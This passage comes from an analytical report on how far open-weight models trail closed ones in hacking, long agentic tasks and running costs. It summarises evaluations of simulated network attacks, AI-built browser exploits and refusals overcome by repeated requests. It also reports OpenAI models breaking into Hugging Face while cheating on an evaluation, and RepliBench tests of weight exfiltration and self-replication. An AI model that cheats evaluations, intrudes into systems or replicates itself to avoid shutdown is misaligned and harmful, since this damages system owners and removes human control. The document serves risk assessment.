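All these lags start on the day a closed model is released, although its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, the public version.

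This changes the result for Ergo considerably. Amazon's model matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If Mythos already had the same abilities when its training ended, the lag from that date was 175 + 114 = 289 days, or about nine and a half months. The estimate is rough because developers often improve a model between the end of its main training and its release.

The part of the lag that comes from unreleased models may now be growing. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The three internal Anthropic models that Kaplan's charts revealed also suggest this.

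The hidden months add to Toner's adaptation buffer only if developers disclose what they find. If a company tells governments and software makers about a new skill as soon as it finds it, they have several months more than the published lag to prepare.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose researchers find a lag of four months for one capability and seven for another. To decide whether the second spreads more slowly, they need to know how large the error in each estimate could be.

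Random error alone can produce small differences between lags. Epoch AI's 2025 interval extends about two months either side of the estimate. If two lags each have that much independent error, their difference is uncertain by about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 months. A difference of less than three months is therefore weak evidence that the lags really differ, even when one evaluator has tested the same models in the same way for both capabilities. Three months is a minimum, because Epoch AI's interval is for an average over many benchmarks and a single capability usually has fewer.

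If the two lags come from different evaluators, or one comes from public tests and the other from private ones, the difference between them should be more than six months to be meaningful. DeepSeek V4's lag varied by that much, from two months on one set of tests to eight on another. Unreleased models matter less here because a developer that holds back a model holds back all its skills at once. They would distort the comparison only if the public version lacked particular skills.

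None of the differences between the general results is large enough. The lag on the furniture test differs from the lag on Epoch AI's general index by three months. UK AISI found a lag of four months on a general index and at most eight months on METR's time horizons, so its results differ by at most four months even though the two sets of tests are very different.

Evaluators disagree on whether open models trail further in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's October estimate of the hacking lag, 6–7 months, is longer than its May estimate of the general lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only four in hacking. UK AISI put the same model four to seven months behind in hacking.

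### Why an average can mislead

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, θ. CAISI therefore assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at everything else, apart from chance. This is a convenient way to summarise progress, but it cannot show capabilities spreading at different speeds. CAISI deals with this for hacking by fitting a separate scale to the hacking tests. Its general scale weights five fields equally, one of which is natural science as a whole, so a model could be far behind in practical virology with little effect on its overall score.

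Compared with the leading closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger at front-end coding than at hacking. In July 2026 it beat those models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below them in hacking. That result came from a small set of tests, and the model's overall hacking score rested on only one benchmark. But the gap was clear in a simulated attack on a company network, where Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and the best closed models completed 28.5.

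A lag also doesn't show whether a model has become dangerous. Although Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models, it completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but a criminal attacking a similarly weak target could keep trying after failed attempts.

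## Cyber offence: from model skill to intrusions

Evaluators have measured several times how far open models lag in hacking, and most of their results fall between four and seven months. That is close to the lag in general ability, so hacking skill seems to spread about as fast as other skills. The resulting damage is harder to estimate because most of the tests use simulated networks that nobody is defending, and reports of real attacks rarely identify the model the attacker used.

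### Why hacking should spread quickly

Much of hacking is ordinary programming. To fix a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out which input makes it fail, and writes a correction. An intruder takes the same first two steps, then writes a program that triggers the bug on purpose. A company that trains a model for paying programmers therefore also teaches it many of the skills an intruder needs, even if the company doesn't intend to.

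Computers can also check whether an attack worked. A common exercise hides a secret string inside a practice system, and a model that returns the string must have broken in. Training by trial and error requires marking an enormous number of attempts, which takes almost no effort here. Software can also confirm partial success. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that UK AISI and CAISI have used, tracks a model's progress through a series of milestones. These range from reaching the faulty code or crashing the program to running any code the model likes on the target, which amounts to taking it over.

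Cyber offence doesn't require a laboratory. Practice targets are software, so a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a failed attempt uses up only computation. An experiment with a biological virus can take weeks and has to be done by hand. Skilled intruders do have tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which parts of a program its programmers are likely to have neglected, but a model can probably pick up a lot of this by practising on real software.

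Being good at programming isn't enough to make a model good at hacking, though. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 at fixing faults in real software but fell far behind on hacking puzzles. General coding ability seems to help, but hacking may also require specific training that not every developer wants to pay for.

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI also considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

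AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks that tested specific skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Of these, 18 were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. AISI used these 70 tasks, from a larger set of 96, so that it could compare the results with those of older models.

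Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the closed models that had led in February. Their results were similar at all four difficulty levels, although there were only eight expert tasks, too few to show small differences. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

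The other main test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to TechInformed, the steps begin with scouting the network and attacking a website, and end with stealing the company's data.

Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models on this test by more than AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months.

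AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long job on track.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shortened, as the midpoint of the newer range is 5.5 months, down from 8. But both ranges come from a handful of models, so the difference could easily be chance.

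The open models were also cheaper to run. The table uses the developers' advertised prices, and its last column compares each open model with the closed model above it on tasks that both solved every time.

| Model | One full run on the network | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

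On short tasks that both models could do reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. An attacker trying thousands of poorly protected targets may care more about the lower price than about a lag of a few months.

Safeguards did little to stop DeepSeek V4-Pro from attempting the tasks. The model sometimes refused, mostly when a task involved reverse-engineering a program, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

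The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. They have no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, a model might lose its access after a couple of failed attempts. The easier networks make every model look more dangerous than it is, but they should not affect the lag much, because open and closed models attacked the same ones. The lag may be slightly overestimated because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

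### After the spring jump

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models from February or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version could complete it in six of ten attempts. AISI said it could not predict from its July estimate whether open models would make the same jump.

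By the autumn, one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares Moonshot's open-weight model with a closed model that was at the frontier in June. AISI ran both on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

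The first network, Doing Life, belongs to an imaginary small company that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the company has disabled the weaker login methods. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi completed them all in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 completed them all in two attempts and reached step 19 on average.

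In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can only get in through a vulnerable public website. Kimi finished once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never finished, getting as far as step 21. Neither model got through the third network, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test could miss a considerable difference between the two models. Their similar average number of steps is better evidence that the models are close in ability.

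Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and published the weights roughly two weeks later. The lag was about the same as in July, even though open models had a much bigger jump to match. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it.

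Each successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs. If those cost about the same, a success rate of one in ten would mean about $420 per break-in.

Epoch AI's October estimate looks slightly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch AI's general index that covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the leading models' scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some rest on only a few tests.

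| Model | Weights | Available in 2026 | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April (limited access) | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out four to five months before it. This lag agrees well with AISI's results, even though Epoch AI used different tests and a different model. The lag would be six to seven months if measured in October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release.

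### How a large gap can go with a short lag

In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on ExploitBench. Each of its 41 tasks starts from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Kimi K3's result may seem inconsistent with the lags above.

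The difference was clearest at the highest level, full control of the target. The US models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 reached it in none.

When the best closed models improve suddenly, open models fall further behind in score but not in time. In Epoch AI's table, the best closed score rose by eight points between March and April, then by only six more over the next six months. An open model that reached the March level in July would be four months behind, but its score would trail by at least the eight points gained in April. Kimi K3 was probably in roughly this position. It outscored GLM-5.2, which had matched February's best closed models on AISI's short tasks, so it was unlikely to be much more than five months behind.

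The design of the tests can also magnify a difference in skill. The steps in The Last Ones mostly follow one another, so a model that gets stuck scores nothing for later steps it could have managed. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average but completed the whole attack once, so it may have been failing at a few difficult points rather than at everything in the second half. But TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so the steps Kimi K3 usually missed were a large part of the work.

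Kimi K3 also seems to have been unusually weak at hacking for a model of its general ability. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and work as an agent. If so, distillation passed on the skills that customers pay for but little of Claude's hacking skill. This is only a hypothesis, but it would mean that a follower can catch up in programming before it catches up in hacking.

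Three months after Kimi K3 came out, K3.1 Pro had roughly matched the best closed models of June at attacking networks. AISI did not test exploit development in December, so the gap on that skill may still be large.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

AISI built the targets used in the network tests. An experiment by Epoch AI came closer to real harm, because its target was Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's code is public, so when Mozilla, the organisation behind the browser, fixes a security flaw, anyone can read the fix before the update reaches users' computers. During this time, called the patch gap, an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it.

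Turning a public security fix into a working exploit used to take expertise and a lot of time, so few attackers could do it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it without human help. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the model received only information that was public on the day that version was released, and it had up to 48 hours to build an attack. It worked in an offline copy of the real environment.

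GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it produced a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without any clicks on the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

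Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preliminary tests and building the environment. A real attacker would have to pay for some of this preparation too, and would need people who could do it. Epoch AI's researchers are not novices, so the experiment does not show that an unskilled person could get the same result by downloading GLM-5.3. But this preparation is mostly software, so once one group has done it, others can copy it as easily as the model.

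Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attacker would need a new exploit each week, at a cost of about $1,000. If each exploit takes two days to build, the attacker might have five days to use it before the next update, and longer against people who put off updating. A criminal group could afford this, though it might find cheaper ways to make money.

No provider's safeguards interfered. Ament and colleagues told the model that the task was a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

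GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. They do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a more capable open model might succeed. Still, the same model reliably broke one browser but not another, so the date on which a model becomes dangerous depends on the target as well as the model.

It also depends on how much help the attacker gets. GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind the closed frontier when it came out, but it was working from published fixes, which show roughly where the flaw is. Software whose code is secret has offered more protection, but Anthropic has already shown that its closed model Mythos can work out flaws from fixes to Windows. Ament and colleagues did not test open models on this, but they expect the threat to grow.

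### What attackers have actually done

The best-documented intrusions happened during tests and involved no criminals. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. They mostly used basic methods, such as trying exposed passwords. These cases show that models can break into real systems, but they provide little evidence about the spread of open models, because the developers were testing their own models or having them tested.

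Evidence of criminal use comes mainly from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In late November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents at organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that let a model carry out an intrusion step by step. Security professionals had originally written these programs to test their clients' defences. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, against the European Commission.

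The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper because people can combine such software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so only part of the rise involves open weights. The NCSC doesn't say how much. If resellers account for most of it, unauthorised access to closed models has mattered more to these attackers than how far open models lag behind closed ones.

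The same announcement supports a sceptical view of the whole danger. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no more than a typical attacker could already get. Criminals have made good money for years from stolen passwords and unpatched servers. As long as these keep working, a criminal has little reason to pay for a previously unseen exploit.

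Evidence from the autumn fits this view. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Attackers could use each published fix as the starting point for an attack like the one on Firefox. Yet *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

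Closed models probably found many of these flaws, since Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders early access to their best models for this purpose. Open models contribute too. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The NCSC's two statements in November are compatible. Attackers can use AI more often without breaking into more systems overall, if AI mostly replaces work they used to do by hand. They can also break into more systems through old weaknesses while ignoring the newly published ones. Part of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising tools such as Artex. Three months is too short to tell these explanations apart, and attackers may need longer than that to exploit the new flaws.

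Many organisations with old weaknesses have escaped attack so far because skilled intruders are few and their time is expensive. The sceptical argument leaves this out, though it does show that the most advanced hacking skills add little to ordinary crime for now. An expert charging $50 an hour who spent 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $1,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on better-protected networks cost $42 each, and an attacker can run many copies at the same time. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient, and to let them attack more targets, without changing their aims.

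For this kind of crime, it hardly matters whether open models are four months behind or seven. They can already exploit well-known weaknesses, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. Organisations that are slow to fix these weaknesses are most at risk. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic, saying that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

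The lag matters more for organisations that keep their systems up to date. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed against Zero Energy, a network with no planted route in and no known weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

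AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with good security would be harder to break into. Even so, AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed models during 2027. If they do, fixing old flaws will still keep out many attackers, but it may no longer be enough to stop an attacker who downloads a model and spends $50.

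## Autonomous work: having the weights and being able to run them

To complete a five-hour break-in, a model needs hacking skill and also has to keep track of what it has tried, notice when something has failed, and carry on for hundreds of steps without anyone correcting it. The few available measurements put open-weight models roughly six to eight months behind closed ones at long tasks, which is at or above the upper end of the range of lags measured on general indexes. Running a model for that long also costs money, but too little per job to stop many people.

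A model that works in this way is an agent. It runs inside a program, usually called a scaffold, that gives it a goal and tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model plans an action and calls a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to a written record, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop continues until the model ends it or reaches a limit on time or text. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, to make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, according to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025).

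### How small errors add up

Suppose one uncorrected mistake ruins a task. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |

These two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but over 100 steps the first would succeed nearly three times as often. It makes half as many mistakes, so it can take about twice as many steps (69 rather than 34) before its chance of success falls to 50%.

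Real agents can often repair their mistakes, so checking its own work can help a model as much as making fewer errors. A model that goes wrong in 2% of steps but fixes half of its errors does as well as one that goes wrong in 1% and fixes none. Weakness at either avoiding or catching errors could explain why GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but stalled partway through the simulated company network.

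### What a time horizon measures

Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes a human, because researchers rarely know how many steps it has. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are measured. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model as an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

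The professionals have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project in advance. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and a colleague who knew the code might need much less time. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The best models' time horizons have grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

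A 50% chance of success is enough only for someone who can try again. If errors accumulated as in the table, a model with a 27-hour horizon could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Nobody has checked that figure properly. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

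The simple formula also leaves out differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only problem, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. So a model fails some long tasks however many times it tries, because it lacks a particular skill.

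Models are also weaker where nobody can easily check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave the two best models on Epoch AI's general index real work from Epoch, and both fell short of the standard it sets for its own employees. It is easy to check whether an agent has broken into a computer, but an operation that depends on choosing the right victim, or on staying unnoticed for weeks, requires more judgement. A time horizon for software therefore probably overstates how long an agent could run such an operation alone.

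### How far open models trail on long tasks

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its measurements in November 2025. The model's horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out that February. That is a lag of roughly eight months.

The estimate is now a year old. louismegatron, a LessWrong user who tried to compare Chinese and American models on METR's data, found no Chinese model in the newer version of the test. But horizons grow at a fairly steady rate, so a lag in months can be converted into a difference in horizon:

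closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If open models are still eight months behind and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best closed model's horizon is 4.7 times as long as the best open model's, or 27 hours compared with about 6. If open models are only three months behind, as Raschka finds for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, the best open model should manage about 15 hours. Both open-model figures are projections, but either would be enough for a job that takes a skilled person most of a working day.

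By the same formula, a model that makes twice as many mistakes has half the horizon, which puts it 3.6 months behind at the current rate. Even a gap as wide as the one in the earlier table, between success rates of 13% and 37%, can close within one or two model releases.

Errors in the human times affect the lag between open and closed models less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same proportion, open and closed models both look better than they are, and the number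 of months between them stays about the same.

Other test results suggest that open models are weaker at long tasks than their general scores imply. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model for long tasks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on a private software test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents tax work and passes an attempt only if it scores at least 95% against a marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%, and Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 passed none.

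With a strict pass mark, as in a long chain of steps, a small error can fail the whole attempt, so modest differences between models become large differences in scores. Scores this close to zero can't be converted into a lag. Some closed models also did badly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed only 0.8% of attempts.

### Buying a longer horizon

Lyptus Research measured AI models' time horizons for hacking, using 291 tasks and time estimates from ten professionals in the field. The Decoder reports that the longest horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months since 2024. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that the open-weight model in the study, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That lag equals one doubling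 time, so GLM-5's horizon should be about half of theirs, or roughly an hour and a half.

This lag is within the four to seven months that UK AISI found using different tasks, and slightly below Barry's six to seven. It is shorter than the eight months for Kimi K2 Thinking, but the two studies used different tasks and each lag is based on one open model, so the difference could easily be chance.

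Lyptus also showed how much a model's performance depends on the compute used to run it. In the main test, each model could use two million tokens per task. The researchers then gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens for each task it had failed, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, or 1.8 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, raising the token limit fivefold had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than the gap between open and closed models.

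Some of the gain probably came from having a second attempt. An agent that failed through bad luck might have succeeded on another try with the original two million tokens. This makes little difference to an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked, because retrying is another way to use compute.

A weaker model can raise its chance of success by attempting a task more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, two attempts at 50% each give a 75% chance. Using this formula, louismegatron calculated that Chinese open models could match most of their closed rivals on METR's tasks by running twice, and would still cost less.

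A commenter objected that the attempts might not be independent. In the results for individual tasks, louismegatron found that Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed those beyond a certain length, while closed models sometimes succeeded. GPT-5's results show how much this matters. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and has an even chance on the rest. A second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, rather than the 75% that independent attempts would give, and no number of attempts gets it past 67%. Repeated attempts make a cheap model more reliable at work it can already do, but they don't give it skills it lacks.

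### What it costs to run a trillion-parameter model

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and takes up about 594 gigabytes, even though Moonshot compresses each weight to four bits. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need 19 of them. It just fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Amazon's Ergo, released this December, is slightly larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. With the same compression, Kimi K3 would need three of these eight-chip servers.

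Renting a server is much cheaper than buying one. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or about $580 a day. But one person working on one task would leave most of that capacity unused. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so a server that holds the whole model can generate text for many users at once. Most people therefore do better to buy tokens from a hosting company.

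LayerLens lists the model at $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, Lyptus's larger budget of ten million tokens would cost between $6 and $25.

Agents read far more than they write because they reread the record before every action. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls, and each adds 500 tokens to the record. The final record has 150,000 tokens, but the agent has read 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) tokens, or about 22.6 million. The job costs about $14. Doubling the number of calls would almost quadruple the reading, so costs rise faster than the length of the work. Hosts often limit this increase by charging less for text the model has just read, and scaffolds can limit it by shortening the record.

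Faster service costs more. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about 8 tokens a second on Moonshot's standard service and about 50 on a faster one, which charges $1.15 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. If the agent wrote the whole record itself, the standard service would take more than five hours, while the faster one would take 50 minutes and cost about $27.

Hosted capacity is plentiful. Cloutier and colleagues report that one company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, enough for four million tasks of ten million tokens each. Someone with a downloaded model and no chips can therefore finish a long job for about $14. Running 10,000 such jobs would cost around $140,000, which a state or a successful criminal gang could afford but most individuals could not.

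Renting also brings back some control, because a host can see what its customers ask for and close their accounts. But hosts may not use this power. No provider's safeguards interfered with Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. A group that rents whole servers and installs the model itself reveals much less to the host about what it is doing.

### Whether costly use keeps a capability scarce

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the growing use of computation at run time could change who has access to advanced AI. When a model answers at once, anyone who obtains its weights gets almost everything the developer has. If the best results require hours of computation for each task, people with the weights but few chips get only a weaker version. Ord concluded that publishing weights would then matter less, and so would protecting them from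 theft.

The argument depends on where developers spend the extra computation, because they can also use it inside the company in a more complex training process. For example, a developer could have a model work on a problem for a long time, then train a new model on the best answers. The new weights would contain the improvement, and anyone who downloaded them would get it without paying for the long computation. Publishing the weights would then matter as much as before.

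Developers are doing both. As Newsroom America notes, trial-and-error training has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and that progress is stored in the weights. But Lyptus's result shows that a finished model can still gain a lot from a larger budget.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that rich and poor people once used the same AI, as Andy Warhol said of Coca-Cola, but thought this had ended when OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the price. For open-weight models, higher costs mostly delay access. If prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then after 8 to 12 months five times as much use will cost no more than the original amount did.

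Some new models cost more than their predecessors. Z.ai charged about 40% more for GLM-5.1 than for GLM-5, and the largest open models keep growing. But an attacker who needs only a fixed level of skill from a model doesn't have to pay for the newest one.

Ord (2025) later softened the claim in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that heavy computation at run time would "somewhat" lower the importance of open weights. This seems about right, because the compute needed to run a model limits how many attacks a small group can carry out at once but barely limits whether it can carry out a single attack.

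### Agents that act on their own

In all these examples, a person chooses a harmful goal and pays for the computation. An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. This can happen before a capability has spread, but the danger grows as it spreads, because more people run such agents and some of them supervise the agents badly.

Self-replication is the skill that would make such an agent hardest to stop, because copies on other machines might keep running after its operator switched it off. UK AISI tests for this with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a secured system, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. In the first published results, five frontier models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but succeeded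 at many of the components. They could rent cloud servers and get weights out past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would keep running.

In tests from the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI again found that the five best models were better at the early stages than the later ones. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* calls the improvement fast.

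Failure on these tests is more informative than success. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate itself. But UK AISI does not claim that a model that can do every task separately could combine them. It also ran the tests in closed environments, with simulated payment services where possible. A high score would not mean that a model would try to replicate without being told to. UK AISI did not name the models in the later round, so the results cannot be used to calculate the lag for open-weight models.

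An open-weight model could copy itself more easily than a closed one because it could download its public weights instead of stealing them. It would still need somewhere to run, and a trillion-parameter model needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. A more recent replication experiment used poorly protected targets, but Live in the Future notes that organisations tend to guard machines with expensive chips most carefully.

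Smaller models could run on more machines but would be less capable. An agent could also copy only its scaffold, which is a small program, and pay a hosting company to run the model. It would then need a steady income, and the host could stop it by closing its account.

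## Persuasion: small models and cheap further training

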